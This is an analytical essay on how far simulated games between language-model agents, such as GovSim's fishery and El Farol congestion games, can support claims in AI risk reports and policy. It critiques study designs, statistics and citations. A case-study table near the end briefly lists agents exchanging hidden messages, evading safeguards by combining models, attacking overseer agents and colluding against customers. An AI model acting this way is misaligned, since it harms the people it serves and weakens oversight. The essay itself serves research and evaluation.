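# How much weight simulated games between AI agents should carry in AI risk reports and policy

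## What a game between AI agents is and what it can be evidence for

A stylized game experiment is a simulation in which AI agents choose among a few actions under fixed rules and payoffs that represent a real situation, such as drivers sharing a road or data centres sharing a power supply. The players in recent experiments are language-model agents, which are language models that a program prompts repeatedly to act toward a goal, usually with some memory of earlier rounds. Some experiments, such as GovSim's simulated fishery, are commons games, in which each player gains by taking more of a shared resource that collapses if all take too much. Others are congestion games, in which an option gets worse for everyone who picks it as more players do. Researchers have a group of agents play and publish how often the group fails.

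These rates reach policy through documents that serve different purposes. A risk taxonomy lists the ways something could go wrong so that planners don't overlook any. An international safety report, such as the International AI Safety Report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises for many governments what researchers know about AI and how certain they are of it. In a regulatory impact assessment, a ministry or agency estimates what a proposed rule would cost and what harm it would prevent, compared with other rules and with doing nothing. A result can justify listing a risk in a taxonomy without being usable in such an estimate.

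### How researchers build one

An agent is a model plus a harness, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains. The harness is the code that writes each prompt, reads the model's answer and calls any tools. In a game, it can be a short script.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses such a script to run the minority game. Eleven agents simultaneously pick side A or side B. Those on the side with fewer players gain a point, and the rest lose one. Every agent gets the same prompt, which contains the rules, the winning sides of the last three rounds, the agent's own choices and payoffs in those rounds, and its score so far. Each agent may write up to three sentences of reasoning and must end with its choice. Agents cannot talk to each other, and the prompt does not identify the other agents' models. A run, meaning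 one complete play from the starting conditions, lasts 100 rounds, and the researchers discard the first 50 so that opening moves do not distort the averages.

One experiment tested whether a stronger model keeps its advantage when many players use it. It mixed agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro with agents running on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, varied the number of Pro agents, and measured the difference between the two groups' average payoffs. A lone Pro agent averaged 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents, but when there were six Pro agents, they averaged 0.33 points a round less.

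The experiment's 31,900 model calls came from 29 runs, each with eleven agents playing 100 rounds. These runs were spread over eleven conditions, with at most three runs in each. Runs are the right thing to count because agents within a run react to the same history, so their choices are not independent observations. Across runs, the lone Pro agent's edge of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so the true edge could easily be zero. Chong and colleagues call their study a pilot and acknowledge its small size. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, made 30 runs per condition and treated the run as the unit of analysis, which is a far better basis for statistics.

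A game's payoffs deserve as much attention as the number of runs, because they can lead even rational agents to a bad collective outcome. In one congestion game, from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an agent earns 10 for visiting a bar that is less than 70% full, loses 2 if the bar is fuller than that, and earns 1 for staying at home. If the chance of a crowd is q, going earns 10 − 12q on average, which is more than 1 whenever q is below 75%. A rational, self-interested agent would therefore go even if it expected the bar to be overcrowded seven nights out of ten. The agents also read in their prompt that going is usually the better choice. For both reasons, frequent crowding in this game would be weak evidence that the agents reason badly.

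### The El Farol bar problem

Both of these games descend from a puzzle that Arthur (1994) set out in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*. One hundred people decide independently each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if at most 60 come and unpleasant if more do. Nobody can consult anybody else, and all that anyone knows is how many came in past weeks. (Arthur wrote "fewer than 60", while Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2004), in *Shedding light on El Farol*, give the bar 60 seats. The argument works for either limit.)

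Suppose that all 100 people trust the same attendance forecast and act on it. If the forecast is 60 or less, everyone goes to the bar and attendance is 100. If it is 61 or more, everyone stays at home and attendance is 0. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong. Better data or a cleverer forecaster cannot help, because the problem comes from everyone acting on the same number.

One way out is for people to decide at random. If each person goes with probability 0.6, everyone can share the forecast "about 60, give or take five" and it will still be right, because no one uses it to decide whether to go. Attendance still varies around 60, so the crowd overfills the bar in about 46% of weeks. A simulated crowd with the same overload rate would be doing no worse than random choice at a well-chosen probability, so any reported overload rate needs a baseline like this for comparison.

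Disagreement among the agents also helps. Arthur gave each of 100 simulated customers its own few rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and had each customer follow whichever rule had lately been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60. Arthur noted that this result would fail if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, because all 100 customers would then always turn up. He left readers to work out what would happen if all the customers had the same set of rules. Agents that all run on one language model come close to that case. In the mixed groups of Chong and colleagues' minority game, the Pro agents' choices correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.25, while the Flash-Lite agents' choices hardly correlated at all.

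### Existence, frequency and comparison

One experiment can support claims of very different strength, as *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) shows. Mori and Johnson put three or four language-model agents into an El Farol game with room for one or two, as a model of machines that request power or bandwidth from a limited supply. They made 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and used the prompt to give agents personalities such as "optimist" or "risk-averse". In their baseline, each player makes a request with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of players. With three players and room for one, that probability is 1/3, and the chance of overloading the system in any round is 7/27, or about 26%.

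An existence claim says that something can happen, so one sound case is enough to support it. When three optimistic language-model agents shared a system with room for one, they overloaded it in 89% of rounds, while players flipping coins would have done so in half. Language-model agents can therefore share a resource worse than players who choose at random. This claim would hold even if many other arrangements worked well, and one did, with three risk-averse agents overloading the system in 25% of rounds. The claim is also modest, because the prompt told the optimists to expect an uncrowded bar.

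A frequency claim says how often something will happen in a stated population. Mori and Johnson sorted their 154 agents into clusters by behaviour and found that 48.1% were "Opportunistic", meaning they requested almost constantly and seldom got anything. That figure describes only those 154 agents, not the deployed population, which consists of the agents that people and firms actually run with their software, limits and human supervision. Nearly three quarters of the agents with an optimist or trend-follower prompt landed in this cluster, so the overall share would have been higher if the researchers had assigned more of those prompts.

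A comparative claim is that one rule or design does better than another under the same conditions. It requires less than a frequency claim, because the absolute rates can be wrong as long as the difference is real. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. But personalities and the method of adding randomness may have differed between the two sets of runs, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, and either could account for some of the gap. Chong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding one line to the prompt, which gave each agent a private random number, and changing nothing else. With two Pro agents in the group, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01, but they did not regain their advantage.

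These claims answer questions that the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 assigns to separate phases. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe the phases in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute. Identification covers what could happen, analysis covers what can be measured about impact and likelihood, and evaluation covers whether the risk is acceptable. Identification needs only an existence claim, and a taxonomy does little beyond identification. An impact assessment needs frequencies to estimate the harm and comparisons to choose between rules.

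### Four kinds of validity

The guide from Reid and colleagues also contains a table of types of test validity. It covers construct, external and criterion validity, along with content validity (whether the test covers all the relevant cases) and consequential validity (what happens if people rely on a wrong result). It has no row for internal validity, which experimenters usually check first.

| Term | The question in plain words | The question put to an El Farol experiment |
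|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the test measure the property that it claims to measure? | Does overload reveal poor coordination, or just obedience to a prompt that asks for optimism? |
| Internal validity | Did the thing that the researchers varied cause the difference that they saw? | Did larger models cause the extra overload, or did a different mix of personalities? |
| External validity | Does the result hold outside the setting that produced it? | Would the same agents overload a real grid that has meters, prices and human operators? |
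| Criterion validity | Does the score agree with a measure that people already trust? | Do models that score badly in the game also cause more recorded outages in use? |

Even a game with clear rules can lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what it is meant to measure. Mori and Johnson compare their four-agent groups with a baseline overload rate of 31.25%, which is what players produce if each makes a request half the time. Those hypothetical players aim to match demand to capacity, whereas the prompt told the real agents to maximise their own payoff. The published payoffs can be used to calculate how often agents with that aim would overload the system. An agent that makes a request wins if at most one of the other three does so too, and an agent that holds back wins only if all three others make requests. Suppose all four make requests with the same probability p. No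 agent can gain by changing its choice when the two chances of winning are equal, that is, when (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³. This gives p ≈ 0.65, at which the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' rate of 53.8% is close to this figure. Much of what looks like a failure to coordinate may therefore be the selfishness that the payoffs reward, and only the larger models' rate of 72.5% is clearly worse than this selfish play would produce.

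Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that is greedy in a stylised Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players would both do well by cooperating but each is tempted to defect, will also be greedy in a complex negotiation over real resources. They suggest multiplying the failure rate in the simulation by a safety factor n, which should be larger the less one trusts the simulation. This acknowledges the gap between simulation and deployment but does not measure it, because nothing in the game determines n. A failure rate of zero stays at zero whatever the factor, and 53.8% doubled is more than 100%. The method is also based on the assumption that failures are more common in deployment, whereas spending limits or a human supervisor might make them rarer. Some regulators already hold engineering and medical simulations to credibility standards that tie the amount of testing to the decision at stake.

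### Agents as stand-ins for people

Some researchers put language models into games to learn about people. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The prompt set no task, and the agents could learn whether the bar was crowded only by going in or by exchanging messages with agents nearby. In ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the comfort threshold of 12. The researchers interpreted this as the human habit of settling for "good enough", a claim about people that needs human data to support it. Without human data, the same runs could also support a claim about the agents themselves, namely that GPT-4o agents will crowd a shared space even when they are not instructed to go there.

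In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) took a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which people had played with their neighbours in a network. They replayed it with language models in place of the people. Of nine models, they kept the one whose average cooperation was closest to the human level. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But the agents differed from one another much less than the people had. On a lattice network, the standard deviation of personal cooperation rates was 0.069 among the agents and 0.170 among the humans. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done. In a game like El Farol, where varied choices keep the bar from overcrowding, agents that are too much alike would be poor substitutes for a human crowd even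 if their average behaviour matched the human average exactly.

Language models can reproduce known experimental results and still be unreliable stand-ins for people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human samples had shown none. For research meant to confirm a hypothesis, they recommend collecting some human responses alongside the simulated ones and correcting statistically for the difference. Such care is not yet the norm. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review of these social simulations, found validation "insufficiently addressed".

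When a game is meant to study the agents themselves, the main check is whether they are the agents people actually run. Reid and colleagues advise configuring simulated agents exactly as in deployment, because a new prompt or tool in effect makes a different agent. An experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this. They told pairs of agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and wrote the instruction either as plain prose or as a bulleted list with the same meaning. The list cut cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2. Format changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Ye and colleagues study simulations of people, where such a large change shows that the result is an artefact of the set-up. In a study of AI agents, the change is itself a finding, since deployed agents also have prompts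 in some format. A cooperation rate for "AI agents" therefore has no definite meaning unless the model and prompt are specified.

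## The commons and congestion experiments behind the claims

The headline figure from GovSim, the commons game that risk reports cite, comes from one model in one set-up. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested models released by spring 2024, from Meta's Llama-2 to OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o did best, with the shared resource lasting to the end in 8 of 15 runs, a survival rate of 53.3%. Every model in the test is now more than two years old.

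### How GovSim works

Five agents, all running on the same model, share a resource for 12 months. In the fishery scenario, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the program carries out the five decisions at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random until none are left. A moderator then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it counts as collapsed and nobody can fish again.

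The prompt gives each agent a name, an income of $1,000 per ton and the goal of earning as much as possible over many months. It also describes the chat as an opportunity to negotiate. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic with different stories. In one, shepherds bring flocks to a common pasture, and in the other, factory owners make widgets, with every pallet polluting 1% of a river.

When the lake is full, the five agents can catch 50 tons, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. Suppose that four agents keep to 10 tons and the fifth always takes 11.

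| Month | Tons at the start | Catch | Tons left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51 | 49 | 98 |
| 2 | 98 | 51 | 47 | 94 |
| 3 | 94 | 51 | 43 | 86 |
| 4 | 86 | 51 | 35 | 70 |
| 5 | 70 | 51 | 19 | 38 |
| 6 | 38 | 38 (agents want 51) | 0 | 0 |

Catching one ton a month more than the sustainable amount empties the lake in half a year. Fish that are caught don't reproduce, so the gap between the stock and 100 tons doubles every month, and the new excess adds two more tons. If all five agents take 11 tons each, the lake is empty in the fourth month. With only one extra ton a month, 70 tons are left at the start of month 5, and a catch of 4 tons each would bring the lake back to 100 by the next month, so the lake collapses this way only if the group keeps ignoring the monthly figures.

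Most of the models failed much more abruptly. Groups running on Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Haiku lasted one month and earned an average of 20 tons per agent, which means they caught all the fish in the lake in the first harvest. The first chat comes after that harvest, so these agents never got to negotiate. For the weaker models, GovSim in effect measures only how much agents choose to catch before they have talked to each other.

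### Results by model, and the effect of one sentence

The table gives survival rates for a selection of models, with five runs in each scenario. The last column shows the results when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs | With the added sentence (fishery / pasture / pollution) |
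|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% | 100% / 40% / 100% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% / 0% / 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% / 60% / 0% |

GPT-4o's average of 53.3% combines a perfect score in the fishery with a single surviving run in the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, while the other scenarios involve two, such as sheep and grass. Claude 3 Opus does not fit this explanation well, since it did better in the pasture than in the fishery. But with five runs per model in each scenario, one run changes the score by 20 percentage points, so a gap of that size could be chance.

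The added sentence applies what moral psychologists call universalization, or asking "what if everybody did that?" It lengthened survival by four months on average. But it also told the agents the exact limit for that month, so the improvement may have come from moral reasoning, help with the arithmetic, or both. One comparison suggests that arithmetic was not always the obstacle. Llama-3-70B was right every time when the researchers asked for the largest catch per person that would keep the lake stable, assuming equal catches, but it chose a sustainable amount in 4% of cases when they asked how much it would catch.

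Piatti and colleagues also report that success on this second question, averaged over the scenarios, explains 92% of the variation between models in survival time. This figure is less informative than it sounds because the test reuses the game's own harvesting question, and so largely measures the same behavior as the game.

The paper's abstract calls communication critical for cooperation, but the evidence is mixed. When the researchers removed the chat, agents overused the resource 22% more often, a clear effect. But survival time fell by only about one month, which chance could explain (p = 0.109). In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted all 12 months without chat. In the pollution scenario, removing it cut GPT-4o's average survival from 9.2 months to 2.4, while Claude 3 Opus lasted longer without it.

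Another test added a newcomer to an established group of GPT-4o agents. The newcomer's prompt said it did not care whether any fish remained. The survival rate dropped from 53.3% to 33.3%, with the group surviving every run in the fishery and none in the other scenarios.

Piatti and colleagues make modest claims about deployment. They expect agents with complex decision-making roles to face cooperation problems like those people face. They describe GovSim as a benchmark of what current models can do, and they list its simplified scenarios as a limitation. They do not estimate how often deployed agents would exhaust a shared resource.

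### Reruns and extensions

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery with three runs per model. Every model that was also in the original study passed or failed as before. Of the new models, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, survived every run, and OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. Adding the universalization sentence took GPT-4o-mini from no surviving runs to a perfect score, much as it had helped other models survive in the original study.

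Curvo and colleagues then replaced the fishery with a game they describe as mathematically equivalent, in which housemates had to remove trash at a loss to themselves before the house became unlivable. Five models that had failed every fishery run, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, survived every trash run. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery game. Curvo and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested: the models try harder to avoid losses than to make gains, and their training text contains many examples of shared household chores. Translating the fishery prompt into Japanese, by contrast, hardly changed how long the groups survived.

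Mixed groups gave a less hopeful result than the study's abstract implies. Strong models did persuade weaker ones to harvest less in some chats, as the abstract emphasises, but persuasion came too late when the first harvest had already done the damage. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every time. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived one run in three, and with three or four it never survived. Four GPT-4-turbo agents, which survived without help on their own, collapsed in every run after one GPT-4o-mini agent joined them.

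Neither study measures the models that people use at the end of 2026. Newer work with this game examines institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) concerns self-governance in a GovSim commons and cites related studies of elected leaders and sanctions. Adding institutions helps researchers compare rules, but it does not update the 53.3% figure.

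Scarcity can affect agents in unexpected ways. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a different resource game, agents spend energy and earn it back by doing jobs. When the researchers halved the available jobs from 12 to 6 a round, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, as expected. But the three small models stayed active throughout, and two agents earned more energy per unit spent than they had when jobs were plentiful. This may be because a shorter list made good jobs easier to find.

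### When the same choice is the wrong choice

All five agents in GovSim's fishery can safely make the same choice, since 10 tons each keeps the lake full, but agents in a congestion game need to make different choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) studies copies of one model playing without communicating. In one of its games, which rewards two players for matching, both copies pick option A and earn 3 and 2 points, while players who randomised as game theory prescribes would average 1.2 each. This tendency to choose alike would hurt both copies in a game that rewards different choices. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment with such a game, in which researchers paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself. The copies made the same choice 27% of the time, against 4% for humans.

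The El Farol simulation by Takata and colleagues, whose agents all ran on GPT-4o, is a milder case. The agents reacted sensibly to crowding. Those inside the bar chose to stay 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded, and those outside a crowded bar mostly waited. Attendance still settled above the comfort limit, partly because agents that had been inside for a long time tended not to leave.

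Takata and colleagues also replaced the word "bar" with "library" and changed nothing else. Agents heading for the bar had gathered in groups before it filled up, whereas agents heading for the library went in one by one. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has absorbed ideas about how people use each place. They propose such agents as a new way to model human group decisions and make no claim about agents that manage infrastructure. They limit their findings to one model, one style of prompt and a small number of runs.

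### Do more capable agents do worse?

Neil Johnson's group at George Washington University has made the strongest claims about infrastructure. In its first study, by Mori and Johnson, larger models overloaded the system more often than smaller ones. The large models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the small ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. These pairs differ in age as well as size, so age is another possible explanation for the gap, beyond those Mori and Johnson acknowledge.

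The published figures are also hard to reconcile. In a batch of large-model runs with four agents, 19 of the 20 agents fell into a cluster of 42 whose members took part in an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. The 20 agents could therefore average at most 48%, even if the cluster's other 23 members never took part in an overload and the twentieth agent always did. But if capacity was two, an overload needs at least three of the four agents, so the larger models' overload rate of 72.5% implies an average of at least 54%. The 20.6% and 72.5% figures can both be right only if the 72.5% includes other runs or the batch used a different capacity.

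Mori and Johnson nonetheless conclude that language-model agents are not safe enough to control congestion in infrastructure by reasoning alone. They recommend that a language model set the general policy and a randomised rule make the moment-to-moment decisions. They add that smaller models may be safer, though this needs a properly matched comparison. Randomising is sound engineering whether or not smaller models are safer, because a calibrated random rule has a known overload rate.

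Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reaches a more general conclusion with much simpler agents. Seven agents share a resource with room for between one and six of them. They run on versions of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia with 124 to 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The models never see the rules, the capacity or a goal. Each receives a string of recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and outputs a probability for every possible next digit. The surrounding software adds up the probabilities of the digits that would fit within capacity. If this sum is x, an agent requests access with probability

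p·x + (1 − p)(1 − x),

where p is the agent's "disposition". An agent with p = 1 tends to go when its model forecasts room, and an agent with p = 0 tends to go when its model forecasts a crowd.

"Increasing intelligence" in the title refers to more sophisticated populations of agents, not better language models. These populations combine different models, let each agent adjust its p over time and, at the top level, use a coded rule to sort agents into tribes. Johnson ran each set-up 20 times, with 500 rounds per run. The most sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and less often when there was room for more. In groups of 15, adding tribes cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of the agents and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

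Much of the main result follows from the formula. Johnson spaces the seven starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so they add up to 3.5. If all seven models make the same forecast, the expected number of requests is 3.5x + 3.5(1 − x), which is 3.5 whatever x is. Such a population starts out making half the possible requests, whether capacity is one or six. It will often overload a resource with two places but rarely one with six. Learning could change this, but Johnson reports that demand in the tribal population stays around three to four even when capacity is plentiful.

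The simplest population, which does best under scarcity, contains no working language model. Its agents make requests at random, with a probability set to match capacity, which is 2/7 for each agent when there are two places. By the binomial formula, they overload the resource in about 32% of rounds. The experiment therefore compares agents whose demand someone has already matched to capacity with agents whose demand starts at half of the group, whatever the capacity.

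Johnson calls the finding "immediately actionable". He advises a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations to use identical, cheap firmware, and a city with five stations to invest in diverse models that learn. He argues that the experiment is more than a proxy for devices that run AI locally, because seven agents and small models are realistic for such devices. But he leaves open whether real devices would form tribes without the coded rule, and he names tests on physical devices as the next step. The charging advice needs those tests first, because it currently rests on coin-flippers that already have the right odds. A manufacturer that knew those odds could apply them without a language model.

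Johnson argues that the problem is not confined to small models, citing the study with Mori as evidence that larger models "were worse, not better". He omits the study's warning that other differences between the runs could explain the gap. He also describes the game as the same one, although Mori's agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and Johnson's did not.

### What a shared model costs

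The minority game that Chong and colleagues ran with Gemini models offers a more precise account of how a better model could lose. Suppose that agents on the weaker model lean slightly towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Agents on the stronger model detect the lean and choose the opposite side with probability q. If the stronger model's share of the population is f, the two groups' pulls cancel out when

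f = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

The stronger agents are usually in the winning minority until their share of the group passes a tipping point, after which they become the crowd they are trying to avoid. The researchers estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which puts the tipping point at 0.14, or between one and two agents out of eleven. The measured advantage disappeared at about 0.13. With so few runs, however, the prediction could have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25, so the close match is weak support.

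At higher shares, the stronger model would tend to lose even if it were not clever, because six agents out of eleven are a majority and tend to lose together if they follow any common rule. Chong and colleagues calculate that six agents with a shared rule that ignores the crowd would trail the others by 0.28 points a round, compared with 0.30 for agents that read the crowd. The measured gap was 0.33.

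Eleven players flipping fair coins would lose an average of 0.25 points each per round, because the larger side always loses. Eleven agents all running on Flash-Lite lost 0.26, about the same, and eleven all running on Pro lost 0.40. These figures come from only three Flash-Lite runs and two Pro runs. Chong and colleagues say that if the pattern holds for larger groups and other models, being different will matter more in deployment than having the best model once many competitors have adopted that model. They say their results are consistent with this but do not confirm it.

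The best evidence on current models comes from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Sixteen agents each have four rounds to finish one job, and in each round they choose to use server A, use server B or wait. Server B can process two jobs a round. Server A is down for the first two rounds and then recovers with room for six jobs, but the status report is two rounds out of date, so it still lists server A as unavailable. The main experiment had 288 runs, 12 in each condition, with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Later experiments added GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

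The clearest herding occurred in a control without any outage. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose server A in the first round. The ten rejected by A all switched to B, and the eight then rejected by B all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the group finished its jobs sooner.

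The same information helped during an outage. In one condition, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 19.8% of deadlines with request counts and 74.0% without them, because a successful request showed that A was working again. The effect of more information on such a group therefore depends on whether the agents most need to discover something or to spread out.

Ezaki and colleagues separated these two needs by fixing the first three rounds in advance. Nine jobs were left for the last round, when A could take six and B two, so at most eight could succeed. They then showed the agents a record of one successful request to A. In all 24 runs where the agents also had the information that a recovery would last, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A, so six jobs succeeded and B went unused.

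Self-interest partly explains the overloads in Mori and Johnson's game, but it does not explain this result. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. If each agent chose B with a probability of about 19%, none could improve its odds by changing its choice, and the group would finish about 7.3 jobs on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents did worse than selfish players who randomise in this way. GPT-6 Luna agents did better when they responded less strongly to good news. With one version of the status report, 74% of them chose A because of its record and the group missed 10.4% of its deadlines, compared with 98% and 17.7% with another version.

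The two layouts contained the same capacity figures, but the longer one added separate timestamps, labels and an empty list of confirmations. One test measured whether agents would try the recovered server without any record of success. When their instructions included a 69-word description of how a server can recover, 1.4% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried it under the short layout and 99.3% under the longer one. Without the description, none tried it under either layout. In one condition with the short layout, adding the description cut GPT-6 Luna's rate of missed deadlines from 60.9% to 6.8%.

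All five models left capacity unused after the researchers shared a success. Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction on how to use it, spread the requests and raised the number of completed jobs for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Giving every agent the same number did not have this effect. Ezaki and colleagues treat this as a design problem and argue that operators who tell agents what is available must also help them spread out. The evidence suits this claim, which describes a mechanism and a remedy and does not predict how often real servers will stand idle.

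### Findings that recur and findings that depend on one design

The most robust finding is that small changes to wording or layout can reverse a group's result. It appears in both commons and congestion games, with models from 2024 to 2026, and in studies by independent teams. One sentence turned failure into success for several GovSim models, and a story about trash did so for others. A longer layout of the same status report sent nearly every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent to a server that almost none had tried with the short one. Personality prompts also reversed the result in Mori and Johnson's game, where groups of trend-followers overloaded the system in 81% of rounds and risk-averse groups in 25%. Some changes, such as the Japanese translation, did not matter.

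Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice when they would gain by choosing differently. This tendency appears in several games, but its strength varies widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents' choices were moderately correlated and Flash-Lite agents' hardly at all, while GPT-6 Luna agents chose identically in one condition and spread out in others. Private numbers helped two of Ezaki and colleagues' models but did not restore the Pro agents' advantage in the minority game, so the evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem.

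The claim that more capable agents produce worse outcomes has much weaker support. In GovSim, the larger models did better. Mori and Johnson's comparison has too many other differences to isolate the effect of capability, and Johnson did not vary model capability. Chong and colleagues found a loss only when agents on the stronger model made up a large share of the group. It may be that better models find the sensible choice more reliably, which would fit all of these results because it helps when everyone should do the same thing but hurts when agents should make different choices. Nobody has yet tested this by running the same models through both kinds of game.

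Several other results are specific to a single experimental design. GovSim's 53.3% is GPT-4o's average over three stories. Johnson's crossover at half capacity depends on how he set the dispositions, and the tribes in his experiment come from his code. The general impression that groups of agents fail also depends partly on which games researchers choose. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested agents that shared a network and agents that acted as rival firms deciding how much to produce. The agents tended to cooperate when the prompts covered several rounds and one player's gain was not another's loss, though the researchers caution that this depends on the prompt, the context and the model. Among rival firms, cooperation means producing less and charging more, which would hurt their customers.

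## How risk reports cite the experiments

GovSim appeared in 2024. By February 2025, a taxonomy of risks from groups of AI agents had used it as a case study. The taxonomy also included a war game between language models. A year later, GovSim was the only multi-agent example in a table of AI failures in the *International AI Safety Report*. A check of these citations against their sources found few outright errors but many missing details, which often determine whether a result supports a claim that a behavior can happen or a claim about how often it happens.

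### Thirteen case studies

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways a group of agents can fail into three modes. In miscoordination, agents that want the same outcome get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, as when rival sellers keep prices high. The report also lists seven risk factors that can cause these failures, such as private information and selection pressures. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report and also helped fund GovSim.

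These definitions are narrower than everyday usage. Two agents that each want the last place on a server want different outcomes, because each wants the place for itself. A congestion game therefore counts as conflict, even when every player has the same prompt.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their categories with 13 case studies and mark each one by the kind of evidence behind it.

| Kind of evidence | Number | Subjects |
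|---|---|---|
| Historical examples | 3 | German petrol prices; the 2010 Flash Crash; automated military deterrence |
| Published research | 7 | Shared resources; military escalation; hidden messages between models; manipulation of financial markets; attacks that spread from agent to agent; failure of cooperation to evolve; getting round safeguards by combining safe models |
| New experiments | 3 | Clashing driving conventions; falsehoods and bias spreading through AI networks; unprompted attacks on overseer agents |

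The historical examples all involve older or simpler automation. In the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged within minutes while trading algorithms reacted to one another. As the symbols in the table show, everything in the case studies about language-model agents comes from experiments. Yet Hammond and colleagues, in describing the scope of their work, group past events, earlier research and new experiments under the label "Real-world examples", which fits only three of the 13 case studies.

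### From "below 54%" to "nearly half of all cases"

Piatti and colleagues say in their abstract that the highest survival rate in GovSim was "below 54%". Hammond and colleagues cite this result in their taxonomy as "Even the most advanced LLMs achieved only a 54% survival rate", and add that the agents exhausted their resource "in nearly half of all cases".

The rounding is harmless, but the case study doesn't say that its figure comes from GPT-4o alone, which exhausted the resource in 7 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-turbo, also among the most advanced models tested, exhausted it more often. Across all the models in Piatti and colleagues' tables, the agents exhausted it in 215 of 240 runs, or about nine in ten. (The paper's text gives the number of models as 15, but its tables list 16.) The case study thus understates how often agents failed in the experiment as a whole.

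The pooled figure would be no better as a forecast, because it gives a small Llama-2 model the same weight as GPT-4o and no firm picks its agents at random.

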